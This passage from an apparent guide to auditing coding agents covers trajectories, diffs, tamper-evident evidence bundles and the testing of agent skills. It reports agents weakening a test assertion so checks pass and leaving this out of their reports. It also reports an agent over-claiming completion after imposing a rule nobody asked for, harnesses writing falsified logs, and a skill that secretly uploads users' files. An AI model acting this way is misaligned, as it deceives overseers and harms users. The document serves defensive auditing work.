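Material missing from a diff can help an auditor find faults. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers examine three coding agents' solutions to 113 tasks, with and without the trajectories. One task was to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. The coding agent's log, but not its diff, showed that it had assumed the new code would still call these functions. A reviewer that read the log tested this assumption and found that the new code ignored them.

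The complete log helped reviewers only a little, raising the average share of known problems they found from 23.0% to 25.9%. It did not help in two of the six combinations of coding agent and reviewer. A shorter version with the agent's messages raised the average to 29.0%, and a map linking points in the log to their evidence raised it to 30.4%. Complete logs contain a lot of superseded code and command output, which may explain the difference. The percentages are rough, because a model compiled the list of known problems by comparing each solution with a reference solution. Still, an auditor short of time should probably read the agent's messages first, test the assumptions in them, and consult the rest of the log as needed.

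### A procedure for inspecting the changes

The inspection ideally starts before the agent does, because a working directory often contains somebody's unfinished edits. Without a snapshot of that state, the final diff mixes those edits with the agent's. Verik, a small open-source tool at an early stage, saves the files before and after a session as Git trees and compares the two, without touching the user's commits or staged changes. Plain Git can do the same with a temporary index, the list of files from which it builds a tree:

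```
GIT_INDEX_FILE=/tmp/audit-index git add -A
GIT_INDEX_FILE=/tmp/audit-index git write-tree
```

The second command prints a hash. The auditor runs both commands again after the session, and `git diff` between the two hashes lists what changed in the meantime.

These snapshots leave out any new files that the project tells Git to ignore, so an agent's changes to an installed library could go unnoticed. They also can't separate the agent's edits from those a person made during the session. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reduces this second problem by taking snapshots just before and after the agent's edits. Often the session is already over and the auditor has only the base and delivered commits. If somebody had unfinished work when the session began, the auditor then needs the trajectory to separate that work from the agent's.

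Next, the auditor lists every changed file, including those the producer's report doesn't mention, and reads first the ones that could affect the checks:

1. Tests and their data files determine what a pass means.
2. Build and test settings can exclude a whole folder of tests with one line.
3. Dependencies bring in code that the diff doesn't contain, and some packages run code during installation.
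4. Permissions include the agent's list of forbidden actions, the credentials available to automated builds, and the setting that makes a file executable.
5. Ordinary code comes last, when the auditor knows how far to trust the checks on it.

Listing all the files can also expose a gap in the claim. The claim about the parsing library covers `tests/`, `bench/` and `pytest.ini`, but a `conftest.py` in the main folder can also change which tests the runner executes.

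Some changes deserve a closer look, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| Change | What it may hide | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed assertion | A wrong result | The agent moved the check to another test | Run the old test on the new code |
| Skipped test | A failure | The test needs a network that the agent's machine lacked | Run it where it can work |
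| Loosened tolerance | A loss of accuracy | Rounding differs between processors | Measure the error on both commits |
| New expected value | Wrong output | The owner asked for different output | Compare it with the request |
| Deleted test file | Several failures | The agent renamed the file or merged it with another | Look for the same tests elsewhere |
| Wider exclusion in the test settings | Tests that no longer run | The excluded files are duplicates | List the tests the runner finds on each commit |

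Software can find many of these changes. Verik applies 23 fixed rules, which cover deleted tests and assertions that can't fail, such as checking that true equals true. It can't determine which explanation is right, and by default it only reports its findings. The earlier re-run with the base commit's tests is usually the most useful guide. If those tests passed, the test edits hid no failure that the old tests could detect, although the weaker tests may still miss a future one.

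### Why an edited test file proves little

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, four agents worked through three-step tasks on small web applications. The tasks asked for new tests, so the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps (88%). An alarm triggered by any edit to a test file would have gone off in most steps.

The study also used a narrower screen, which looked for assertion lines removed from an existing test file, markers that tell the runner to skip a test, and versions that passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones. It flagged 45 steps, in which agents had removed 101 assertion lines, but found no added skip markers and no such versions. In this study, then, even a removed assertion did not indicate that the agent had broken something the original tests covered.

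The 13 over-claims that the study confirmed had little to do with test edits. An over-claim here is a final message that reports the task as complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests pass. Two occurred in a separate set of tasks. The other 11 were in the 504 steps, and all came from Codex CLI working under a one-page file of coding rules. One rule required payment and similar requests to carry an identifier so the service could recognize repeats. Codex CLI also required the identifier for requests where the task hadn't asked for it. Its own tests passed, but the hidden tests never send the identifier, so most of them failed.

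Codex CLI edited test files in all 108 of its steps, so these edits did not help identify the 11 steps with over-claims. An over-claim in this sense does not mean that the agent lied, since its tests passed and its reading of the rule was defensible. The applications had only about 60 to 125 lines each, and one researcher wrote the rules, the tasks and the hidden tests, so the rates may not apply to larger projects.

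### Replaying the log

If the producer supplies a trajectory, the auditor can test it against the files. Under one definition, a trajectory is reproducible if replaying the agent's edits from the base commit gives exactly the committed files, and rerunning its shell commands in the same directory gives output that matches the log byte for byte.

Replaying an agent's logged edits often reproduces the changes it submitted. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the replayed edits matched the submitted changes exactly in 96.7% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. But agents can also change files with shell commands or scripts, and replaying only the editing tool's calls misses those changes. Gupta and colleagues did not run arbitrary scripts in their replay, so they could only assign a script's changes to a likely step in the log.

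The command criterion is much harder to meet. The test runner `pytest` prints how long a run took, so the output of the parsing library's tests will rarely match byte for byte, even if the log is accurate. The auditor should remove such details from both outputs before comparing them, as with reproducible builds. The commands also have to run between the edits, in their original order. Otherwise a test run that failed halfway through the session will pass on the finished code and look like a discrepancy. The log may contain destructive commands, so the auditor should replay it in a sandbox.

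How much an auditor can replay depends on what the log contains. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), the reviewing agents' tools always return the same result for the same files and arguments, so a replay can reconstruct what these agents saw. The auditor can check each reconstructed result against the size recorded in the log. But the log of the agent that fixed the code omits the text of its edits, so nobody can reproduce its intermediate files byte for byte.

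Anyone can write a log that matches on the edit criterion after the changes are made, so a match does not prove that an agent rather than a person made them. Suppose a developer fixes the parser by hand. A short script can turn the finished diff into a series of edit actions, one for each changed block, and replaying them from `7c1e04a` will give the files in `e93b5d2`. The developer can then run some commands and paste the real output into the log, which satisfies the command criterion too.

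The two criteria show only that the log could explain the commit. They are still useful, because a log that doesn't lead to the committed files is incomplete or wrong. A person may have edited the files during the session, or somebody may have altered the log later.

Evidence that an agent did the work has to come from outside the producer's control, for example from records the model's provider kept during the session. Signatures and timestamps can help show who vouched for a log and when. *TrajMark* (2026) proposes hiding a mark in the agent's choices between similar ways of reading a file, so that a checker can locate later tampering. The check covers the agent's actions and whether they succeeded, but not the full text of the outputs, so somebody who changed "3 failed" to "412 passed" in a saved output might escape notice.

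### Records that tie code to a session

Several tools now save the session along with the code. One is Checkpoints, made by Entire, a startup founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke. Kelly (2026) reports in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative* that the company has since launched an alternative to GitHub. Checkpoints saves the prompts, the transcript and a list of the files the session touched, by default in the project's own repository. It also adds an identifier to the commit message, so an auditor can go from a commit to the conversation behind it.

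In *Governing AI Generated Code*, Grøndahl (2026) describes trying Checkpoints at Kosli, which sells compliance software. A script compared the agent's actions in the transcript with the project's list of forbidden actions. It was meant to catch a developer who removes a prohibition before a session and restores it before committing, which leaves no trace in the diff. The script flagged the violation in a local test, but at the time Checkpoints reliably saved the full record only for the first commit of a session.

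Grøndahl's claim that such a developer can't clean up the transcript seems too strong. The transcript comes from the developer's own machine, and Entire's protections assume that the attacker doesn't control that machine. A developer can also delete the identifier from the commit message before committing.

Other tools record authorship line by line. *Track AI Code all the way to production*, by Git AI (now part of OpenAI), describes an extension to Git that links each line of AI-written code to an agent, a model and a prompt. The extension stores these links in Git notes, short texts attached to commits. Albu and colleagues explain that adding a note leaves the commit's hash unchanged. This is convenient for developers, but it means the hash can't be used to detect changes to the note. The open-source tool agentdiff can sign its records. Tracybot links each line to the full exchange that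 produced it, including earlier planning prompts, because the final prompt may be no more than "go ahead".

These tools can't show that a person wrote the lines they don't attribute to an agent. Git AI reports that updates to Copilot CLI, Codex Desktop and Cursor each "silently left AI edits untracked" until it adapted to them. agentdiff records edits only in repositories where someone has set it up. Whether a line counts as human or agent work also depends partly on definition. Tracybot still attributes a line to the agent after a person edits it, as long as the old and new versions score above 0.75 for text similarity. Some participants in a survey by Albu and colleagues found the choice between human and agent too simple for code that both had worked on.

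The share of AI-written lines matters little for an audit of quality. Grøndahl points out that a developer who reviews a change carefully and asks the agent for corrections will appear to have edited nothing.

The tools differ in how much of the conversation they expose.

| Tool | What it keeps | Where it keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Prompts and full transcript | The project's repository or a separate one |
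| Git AI | Line authorship and redacted sessions | Authorship in the repository, sessions outside Git |
| agentdiff | Line authorship and about 100 characters of each prompt (optional) | The project's repository |
| Tracybot | Line authorship, prompts and responses | The project's repository |

Anyone who can read a repository can read the session data in it. People write prompts less guardedly than commit messages, and Grøndahl expects them to write prompts differently once they know that managers or auditors may read them. Some of Tracybot's survey participants also warned that companies could misuse the records to monitor developers.

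Removing secrets before saving reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Entire removes passwords and keys that it recognizes, but it doesn't scan images, and its filter for personal data is off by default. Deleting a branch leaves its checkpoints in place, according to Scarlett (2026), so a record can remain after the work it describes is gone. Strangers do read these records in public projects. Baumann and colleagues collected the sessions in their dataset from public checkpoints, and removed names, phone numbers and credentials before releasing it.

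Measures that protect privacy can also remove evidence. Tracybot shares only snapshots of committed files, so an experiment in a file the developer never committed stays on the developer's machine, where an auditor won't see it. For a public project, it seems better to keep complete records in a separate private repository, which Checkpoints allows, and give the auditor access to the sessions under audit.

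### The loosened assertion in the parsing library

Suppose the diff between `7c1e04a` and `e93b5d2` contains the parser, a new test file, and one changed line in an existing test:

```diff
-    assert first == second == expected
+    assert len(first) == len(second) == len(expected)
```

This is the unstable test from the re-run, and `first` and `second` are the lists of records that its two threads get. The old line compares the records themselves, while the new one compares only how many there are.

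For the re-run, the auditor had restored the old assertion, which failed about equally often on both commits. Suppose the saved output of every failure shows the right number of records but has one field in the wrong place. Then the new assertion would have passed every time, so the agent did weaken the test.

The auditor then looks for the reason in the trajectory. Suppose it contains a run that ended with "1 failed, 411 passed", the edit to this line, and a second run with "412 passed". Between the two runs, the agent called the test "too strict", but it never ran the test on the base commit. The failures on the base commit suggest that the agent ran into an existing problem and silenced the test without investigating, rather than covering up a fault of its own, as the order of events might imply.

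The claim that the agent weakened no test is still false, because it allowed new test files but no changes to existing lines. The agent's report also didn't mention this change. The earlier result for the 412 tests stands, because those runs used the old assertion. The auditor reports that the agent replaced a comparison of records with a comparison of counts, which hides a fault that existed before the agent started. The owner should restore the old line and investigate how the library handles two threads. Without a trajectory, the auditor could have reached the same verdict from the two commits and the re-runs, but could not have said whether the agent ever saw the test fail.

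## Making the audit record verifiable by outsiders

The auditor of the parsing library now has a verdict on each claim, but nobody else has seen the evidence. Suppose a bank wants to use the library and trusts neither the agent's producer nor the auditor, whom the producer may have paid. The bank needs more than the verdicts to check the audit. It has to be able to repeat the work or examine records that neither party could have altered unnoticed.

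### What goes into the evidence bundle

An evidence bundle is the set of files, logs, results and identifiers that lets somebody else repeat the audit or dispute it.

| Item | Content for the parsing library |
|---|---|
| Claims | The four claims, with the deviations the auditor permitted before the first run |
| Hashes | Full hashes of both commits and of every file in the bundle |
| Environment | Image `b81f`, the virtual machine software, the processor, and the time and memory limits |
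| Commands | Every command in order, including those that failed |
| Raw outputs | Complete output of 118 test runs and 20 benchmark runs |
| Changed files | The diff between the two commits, including the loosened assertion |
| Network log | Every connection the code attempted, or a statement that there were none |
| Departures from the claim | 59 test runs per commit, where the claim describes one |
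| Not checked | Windows line endings, and any operating system other than Linux |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also proposes naming who wrote each record and fixing the rule for reaching a verdict. Under its rule for claims about every action, one authentic exception contradicts a claim, while supporting it requires evidence that no exception is missing from the records. If neither is available, the claim is undecidable, and the audit should name the record that would have settled it.

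In the parsing library, the one loosened assertion refutes the claim that the agent weakened no test. The finding that 4 of 59 runs failed is harder to support, because it depends on the auditor having published every run. An auditor who wanted a lower failure rate could run the suite 200 times and publish only the best 59, and the bundle would look just as complete.

### A hash chain with three entries

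A hash chain exposes changes to part of a log. Each entry stores the hash of the one before it, as Git commits do. Real chains use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy function shows the mechanism. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the number of failed runs, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100.

| Entry | Failed runs | Stored previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
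|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base commit, 59 runs | 3 | 100 | 7 × 100 + 13 × 3 = 739 | 739 |
| 2. Delivered commit, 59 runs | 4 | 739 | 7 × 739 + 13 × 4 = 5,225 | 225 |
| 3. Hidden test, one run | 0 | 225 | 7 × 225 + 13 × 0 = 1,575 | 575 |

If somebody changes the four failures in entry 2 to zero, the entry's hash becomes 173. Entry 3 still stores the original hash, 225, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

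But whoever holds the whole file can rebuild it. They store 173 in entry 3, whose hash then becomes 211 (the last three digits of 7 × 173 = 1,211). Every link matches again, but the final hash, called the head, is no longer 575. The bank can detect the change if it noted the original head beforehand, but not if it has only the new file. Falsifying entry 3 is even easier, because no later entry stores its hash.

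Anyone can calculate SHA-256, so it doesn't prevent such a rebuild. It does prevent a false entry from having the same hash as the true one. The toy function allows this, because an entry with 1,004 failures would have the same hash as one with 4.

### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A digital signature shows who vouches for the record. The auditor calculates it from the head with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Unless someone has stolen the private key, the bank then knows that the auditor approved exactly this record, but the auditor can still sign a different version next month.

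An outside service can prevent backdating by signing the head together with the current time, which shows that the record existed by then. Timestamping the audit plan before the official runs also makes it harder to adjust the number of runs or the tolerance to suit the results, although the auditor could have made trial runs first.

An auditor could also timestamp several versions and show the bank only the best one. A public, append-only log helps because anyone who checks it will find the other versions. Someone independent has to run the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log is in the operator's own trust domain.

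An attestation is a signed statement that a named party ran a named process on identified inputs and got identified outputs. Without this link between inputs and outputs, a genuine signed test log ending in "412 passed" might belong to another commit.

None of these devices shows that a record was true when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

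Their remedy is a second record, which a separate process writes outside the harness. It logs the traffic between harness and model, the processes that start and the files that change. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, comparing the two records detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had dropped some of the model's tool calls from its own records, a fault nobody had planted.

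The second record needs to cover processes as well as messages. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failing test output to passing before it reached the model or the harness's record. The message log then contained the same false output, but the exit codes of the test processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

Whoever runs the sandbox could falsify the second record too. The model provider's stored copies of the model calls are then a useful check on it. In one set of runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the second record byte for byte. This check works only if the provider keeps such copies and releases them. The tasks took at most seven minutes each, so the detection rates may not hold for long sessions.

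*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that when an agent calls another service, that service sign a receipt and publish it in encrypted form. The agent would then no longer be the only source of evidence about its calls.

### in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore

Outsiders can check attestations more easily if everyone uses the same format. Software developers already have standard formats for showing where a package came from and how it was built.

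in-toto defines the format of the statement. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the information about them. A further field gives the predicate's type, so software knows how to read it. For the parsing library, the subject could be commit `e93b5d2`, and the predicate could list the image, the command, the number of runs and the hash of the output. A signed envelope goes around the statement.

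SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) deals with how far to trust provenance, its term for information about a build. The *Build* track has three levels above zero.

| Level | Main requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Provenance describes how the producer built the package | Catches mistakes, but anyone can easily forge it |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
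| L3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing secrets away from build steps | Tampering during the build |

Sigstore handles the signing. According to its *Overview*, the signer creates a temporary key pair and proves their identity through an existing login provider. A certificate authority called Fulcio then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity and expires after ten minutes. The signer signs once and discards the private key, and a public log called Rekor stores the file's hash, the signature and the certificate. A verifier needs a trusted record of the signing time to confirm that the signature was made within those ten minutes.

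This spares developers from guarding a key for years, but outsiders still have to trust the login provider and the log. Sigstore's *Security model* treats a valid login token as enough proof of identity. It also notes that the operator of the log, Rekor, could fake timestamps more easily over short periods than over long ones, and that long-term trust requires someone to monitor the log.

An attack in May 2026 showed that a malicious package can carry a valid attestation. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers submitted a proposed change to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and a faulty setting let their code run with the project's permissions. The code planted files in a cache that the official release process later reused. There it read the process's login token from memory, signed through Sigstore and published 84 malicious package files. The attestations correctly named the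 repository, the workflow and the build service, but the service met only L2, which did not require it to keep builds from influencing one another.

An auditor should therefore sign from outside the sandbox, where the audited code can't reach the key. Even meeting L3 doesn't show that the source code is good. SLSA recommends combining provenance with a policy on what to accept, and describes independent rebuilds as another safeguard. If the build was reproducible, someone rebuilding without the poisoned cache would have produced different files.

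### Applying the standards to agents' changes

In July 2026 the TODO Group, a community of people who manage companies' use of open source, published an account of using these standards for agent-written code. The group points out that running the same prompt twice may produce different code. Outsiders therefore generally can't reproduce how an agent wrote something, but they can check whether the result has changed, which tests ran and who approved it.

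OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, turns a request into a specification with criteria that software can check, writes or modifies the code, and runs the checks. If the checks pass, it uses in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore to produce a signed attestation that records how it made the change. A project can require approval from several people, for example two out of three, so that nobody merges their own work. Copies of the repository include the attestations, and outsiders can verify them offline.

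The account describes a demonstration and gives no measurements of how well the system works. Signatures also can't reveal whether OpenFab has misread the request. OpenFab writes both the criteria and the code, so if both rest on the same misreading, the attestation will be accurate but the code will have passed the wrong checks. For the parsing library, the human approver would have to read the criteria and check whether they cover a quoted field with a line break.

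Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose an in-toto statement that ties a commit to the agent sessions behind it. It contains the hashes of the session logs, the harness, the accountable owner and the outcome, with optional fields for human reviewers. This would help an auditor find the right trajectory. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report running them, and they warn that a valid signature does not show that the statement is complete or true.

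### Run directories and proof of execution

Bhardwaj and colleagues have released software that produces a record an outsider can check independently. In their Bounded Loops system, an agent attempts a task and a separate check, called a gate, tests whether the task is done. Each attempt adds a row to a hash-chained file in a run directory. The row includes the gate's command, its exit code and part of its output.

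The command `bl verify` reads the directory and reports separately whether the chain is consistent, whether the head matches a copy kept elsewhere, and whether the file accounts for every attempt. If it can't perform a check, it returns an error instead of treating the missing evidence as a pass. It can also distinguish a half-written last row, which suggests an interrupted run, from an edited row.

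The chain contains no secret, so replaying it can reveal tampering but can't authenticate the writer. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who rewrites the whole file can recalculate every link. How far to trust the record therefore depends on who holds the chain's head. A copy in the operator's terminal is weak evidence, while one countersigned by a service that the run can't reach is much stronger.

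They prove that the system can't report a task as done without a passing verdict from the gate, but the proof doesn't show that the verdict was correct. A later audit of their own software found that each gate supplied its own name for the record, so a verdict could be recorded under another gate's name and the chain would preserve the error. The harness now supplies the name.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, also want to show that an agent stayed within its authority. They represent a run as (C, T, R):

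- C, the contract, states who the agent acts for, what it may do and for how long.
- T, the event stream, is a signed and hash-chained record of what it did.
- R, the replay context, holds software versions, random seeds and saved responses from outside services.

A validator confirms that the three are well formed and then makes five checks. A valid permission must come before everything else, and each action with an effect needs its own permission from a component called the gateway. Refused requests must have had no effect, the chain must be intact and the signatures valid, and each event must match the saved context. If every check passes, the system can issue a certificate. In one example, an agent looks up two weeks of share prices. If somebody later replaces the downloaded prices, the hashes no longer match. If nobody saved the prices, the run can't be replayed.

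Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one computer. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66% of the time for a single small action but 4.4% for a batch of 50. In 10,000 trials of each attack, the validator rejected every altered record and every action that bypassed the gateway. They point out that the design guarantees these rejections, so the trials confirm that the mechanism works but not that the system is secure.

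The approach also depends on the event stream containing every real effect. To support this assumption, Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to make lasting changes, and that component must record each change before making it. A leaked credential would break the guarantee. They leave for future work tests across several machines, replay after 30 days of storage, and ways to prove validity without revealing the full record. A certificate also can't show that the contract was sensible. If the contract let the agent edit `tests/`, loosening the assertion in the parsing library would be valid.

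### Checking the records or running the work again

The word "replay" can be confusing here. `bl verify` replays a chain by recalculating hashes, while Rhodes and Kang's replay repeats the agent's steps with saved responses. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) lists seven meanings and stresses the difference between serving a recorded result and making a new call, which matters because only a new call can reveal that the recorded result was false.

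| Method | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate hashes and check signatures | Seconds for a small bundle | Later changes to the files | False entries present from the start |
| Compare with a second record | Storage for that record, 2.78 times the original in Dai and colleagues' test | Omitted and invented events | Events outside both records |
| Replay with saved responses | Computing time, but no new calls to outside services | Steps that don't lead to the recorded result | False saved responses |
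| Fresh re-run | 79 minutes for the parsing library's 118 test runs | False test results | How the agent worked |

A fresh re-run is the strongest evidence for claims about the code, because the bank doesn't have to trust anyone's account of the earlier runs. The bank has to rely on records to check claims about the agent's behavior, such as whether it saw the test fail before editing it, because a new session might go differently.

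An outsider can save money by re-running only a sample. Suppose a bundle covers 20 claims and the auditor invented the results for four. If the outsider re-runs five claims at random, and a re-run always exposes an invented result, the chance of missing all four is

(16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) × (13/17) × (12/16) = 0.28.

Checking a quarter of the re-runs would therefore catch the auditor 72% of the time. The outsider should choose which ones to check only after the auditor has published the head. Otherwise, an auditor who knew the selection could do those five re-runs properly and invent the rest.

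### Evidence that has to stay private

Some evidence can't go into a public bundle. The code may belong to a company, hidden tests lose their value once agents can read them, and logs often contain personal data. If `linebreak.csv` were an extract from a customer's order records, the simplest solution would be to replace it with an invented file that triggers the same bug. The auditor would then have to run both commits on that file and report the substitution.

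If no substitute will do, the auditor can redact the record before hashing it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' rows include file paths, which often contain a user's account name, and test output, which can contain data from the tests. They remove such details before calculating the hash, because removing them afterwards would break the chain. Deleting individual rows would also break it, so they can delete only whole runs.

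Encrypting the sensitive parts before hashing gives more flexibility. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log whose owner can disclose single events to a chosen reader. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an operator can later delete the encrypted contents while keeping the rows and the hash chain. An outsider can then see that an entry existed but can no longer check what it contained.

The auditor can publish a hash of the hidden tests now and the tests themselves once they are no longer in use. The bank can then confirm that nobody changed them. A bare hash is risky for short or predictable text, such as customer numbers, because an outsider could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, and the auditor reveals the string together with the text.

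If the code itself must stay private, a trusted reviewer can examine the full bundle, re-run part of it and sign a summary. SLSA has a format for this, the Verification Summary Attestation, in which a verifier combines several attestations into one published result. The bank then has to trust the reviewer instead of the auditor, so it should have a say in choosing the reviewer. The public summary should give the hash of the full bundle, the claims the reviewer re-ran and the parts the reviewer could not see. In a later dispute, a second reviewer can use the hash to confirm that they have the same files.

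## Auditing a skill before and after it is installed

A skill is harder to audit than a library because the effect of its instructions depends on the model that follows them. Suppose the producer of the parser fix also publishes a skill called `sheet-import`, which tells agents how to turn customers' spreadsheets into clean tables with the parsing library. It contains SKILL.md and a short script that counts rows. The auditor can test the script like any other code. But SKILL.md tells the agent to compare the row counts before saving. One model may follow this instruction every time and another only sometimes, while a third would compare the counts without being told.

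The danger also depends on the model, because commands in SKILL.md run only if the model issues them. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) estimates that about 40 skills in its collection had a genuinely risky command in an installation script, compared with about 910 that had one in SKILL.md. An auditor who examined only the scripts would miss most of the risky commands, but counting every risky command in SKILL.md as a certain attack would overstate the danger.

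When the model issues such a command, little prevents it from running. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that installing a skill just means copying a folder, and the skill can then use whatever files, network access and credentials the agent already has.

The auditor also has to read the instructions and the code together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files that requires the agent to finish by running a "backup" script. The script uploads the file to an outside server, so the skill sends away every presentation the user edits. An auditor who read only the instructions or only the code could miss this, because backups are routine and many honest scripts upload files.

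Publishers usually imply that a skill is both helpful and safe, which are separate claims. An auditor can test whether it helps by comparing an agent's work with and without it. Testing whether it is safe first requires a specific claim that could turn out to be false. For `sheet-import`, the claim might be that the agent reads only the spreadsheet the user names, writes only to the output folder, and contacts only the publisher's website. *Trust No Skill*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, proposes a similar test that compares what a skill declares with what its metadata, code and instructions actually do. Most skills in the registry it examined deviated from their declarations. This doesn't necessarily indicate malice, because a declaration may simply have been written carelessly.

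### Testing whether a skill helps

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes SkillAudit, a system that tests both claims for any skill with a SKILL.md file. Most skills are made for one narrow kind of work, so a fixed set of tasks would suit few of them. SkillAudit instead has a model read SKILL.md and derive three tasks from it, each with a checklist for judging the result. The agent sees only the goal of each task, because seeing the checklist or the analysis of the skill would teach it the skill's procedure even in runs where it is supposed to work without the skill.

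An agent then does each task twice in a sandbox, once with the skill available and once without. Everything else stays the same. The sandbox records the agent's actions, the files it changes, its network requests, and the time and tokens it uses. Finally, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) checks both results against the same list. The pass-rate gain for one task is

gain = (items passed with the skill − items passed without it) / items on the list,

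and the skill's gain is the average over its valid pairs of runs. With invented results, the calculation for `sheet-import` looks like this:

| Task | Items | Passed without | Passed with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with line breaks inside cells | 8 | 4 | 7 | 0.375 |
| Spreadsheet with two header rows | 10 | 7 | 8 | 0.100 |
| Ordinary spreadsheet | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.158 |

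On the ordinary spreadsheet, the agent already passes every item without help, so no skill could produce a positive gain.

The researchers tested 226 popular skills from 23 occupational categories. With Codex and GPT-5.4, the average pass rate was 0.763 without the skill and 0.946 with it, a gain of 0.183. The gain was generally smaller for agents that did better on their own:

| Harness and model | Pass rate without the skill | Average gain |
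|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 0.630 | 0.248 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 0.647 | 0.207 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 0.718 | 0.185 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.763 | 0.183 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.794 | 0.130 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.799 | 0.164 |

Much stronger models have come out since, so the same skills would probably add less today. The gain also depends on the harness. With office and administrative skills, Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.425 in Claude Code but only 0.118 in OpenCode. Depending on the configuration, 3.8% to 10.9% of tasks went worse with the skill than without it.

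These gains probably overstate what a user would see in everyday work, because SkillAudit designs its tasks around things the skill covers and the agent lacks. The checklist also comes from the skill, so if `sheet-import` puts dates in a particular format and the checklist requires it, an agent without the skill loses a point for a convention it never saw. An auditor can reduce both problems by adding a few tasks from the user's real work and basing the checklist on what the user needs.

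SkillAudit ran each task only once with the skill and once without, so the result for any single skill is imprecise. If an agent's pass rate on the same task varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.28. The average of three such differences would have a standard error of 0.16, almost as large as the average gain. Ten pairs of runs per task would reduce the standard error to 0.05. The average over all 226 skills is much more reliable because it comes from 643 pairs.

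Single runs also distort comparisons between easy and hard tasks. On the 93 tasks where the agent scored below 0.5 without the skill, the average gain was 0.648, and on the 384 tasks where it scored above 0.8, the average gain was 0.034. Skills surely help more on tasks where the agent would otherwise score poorly, but some of the low scores must have come from an unlucky run and would have risen on a second attempt even without the skill.

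The skills cost time and tokens on average. SkillAudit calculates the time saved in each pair as

(time without the skill − time with it) / time without the skill,

and does the same for tokens, leaving out pairs in which either run failed every item. With Codex and GPT-5.4, the averages were −0.133 for time and −0.238 for tokens. This looks like a 13% slowdown, yet the average time per task rose only from 157 to 165 seconds, and average token use from about 40,000 to 43,000. The formula itself exaggerates the cost when times vary by chance. If one run takes 100 seconds and the other 200 for no particular reason, the result is −1 when the slow run had the skill and +0.5 when the fast one did, which averages −0.25 instead of zero. An auditor should report the plain averages as well.

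### Testing whether a skill is safe

To check the safety claim, SkillAudit starts with a static scan, which reads the skill's files without running anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks for 21 risk patterns in five groups: prompt injection (text meant to override the agent's instructions), sending data elsewhere, excessive permissions, risky dependencies, and poor robustness, such as a network request with no time limit. Each pattern has a high, medium or low severity.

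To check the scan, the researchers ran it on 29 skills in which experts had planted 186 risks. It found 169 of them, including 64 of the 66 high-severity ones, and raised 50 false alarms. Among the high-severity patterns, it did worst on access to credentials, finding four of six. Natural risks may be harder to spot than planted ones.

An agent may not act on a risk found in a skill's files, so for every finding, SkillAudit builds a task meant to trigger the risk and gives it to an agent with the skill installed. A model then reads the logs and gives a verdict, which determines an exploitability score between 0 and 1.

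| Verdict | What happened in the run | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent carried out the whole risky action | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Suspected | Strong signs, but incomplete evidence | 0.51 to 0.85 |
| Agent refused | The agent blocked the risky action | 0.50 |
| Path exists, not triggered | The action seemed reachable, but did not occur | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Likely false positive | The agent hardly engaged with the predicted path | 0.10 to 0.19 |
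| No runtime test | Nobody tried | 0.60 |

The safety score starts at 100 and loses points for each finding:

score = max(10, 100 − Σ w × e × x).

Here w is 15, 10 or 5 for high, medium or low severity, e is the scanner's confidence that the risk exists, and x is the risk's exploitability. A score of 100 counts as "pass", 80 to just under 100 as "caution", and anything lower as "risky".

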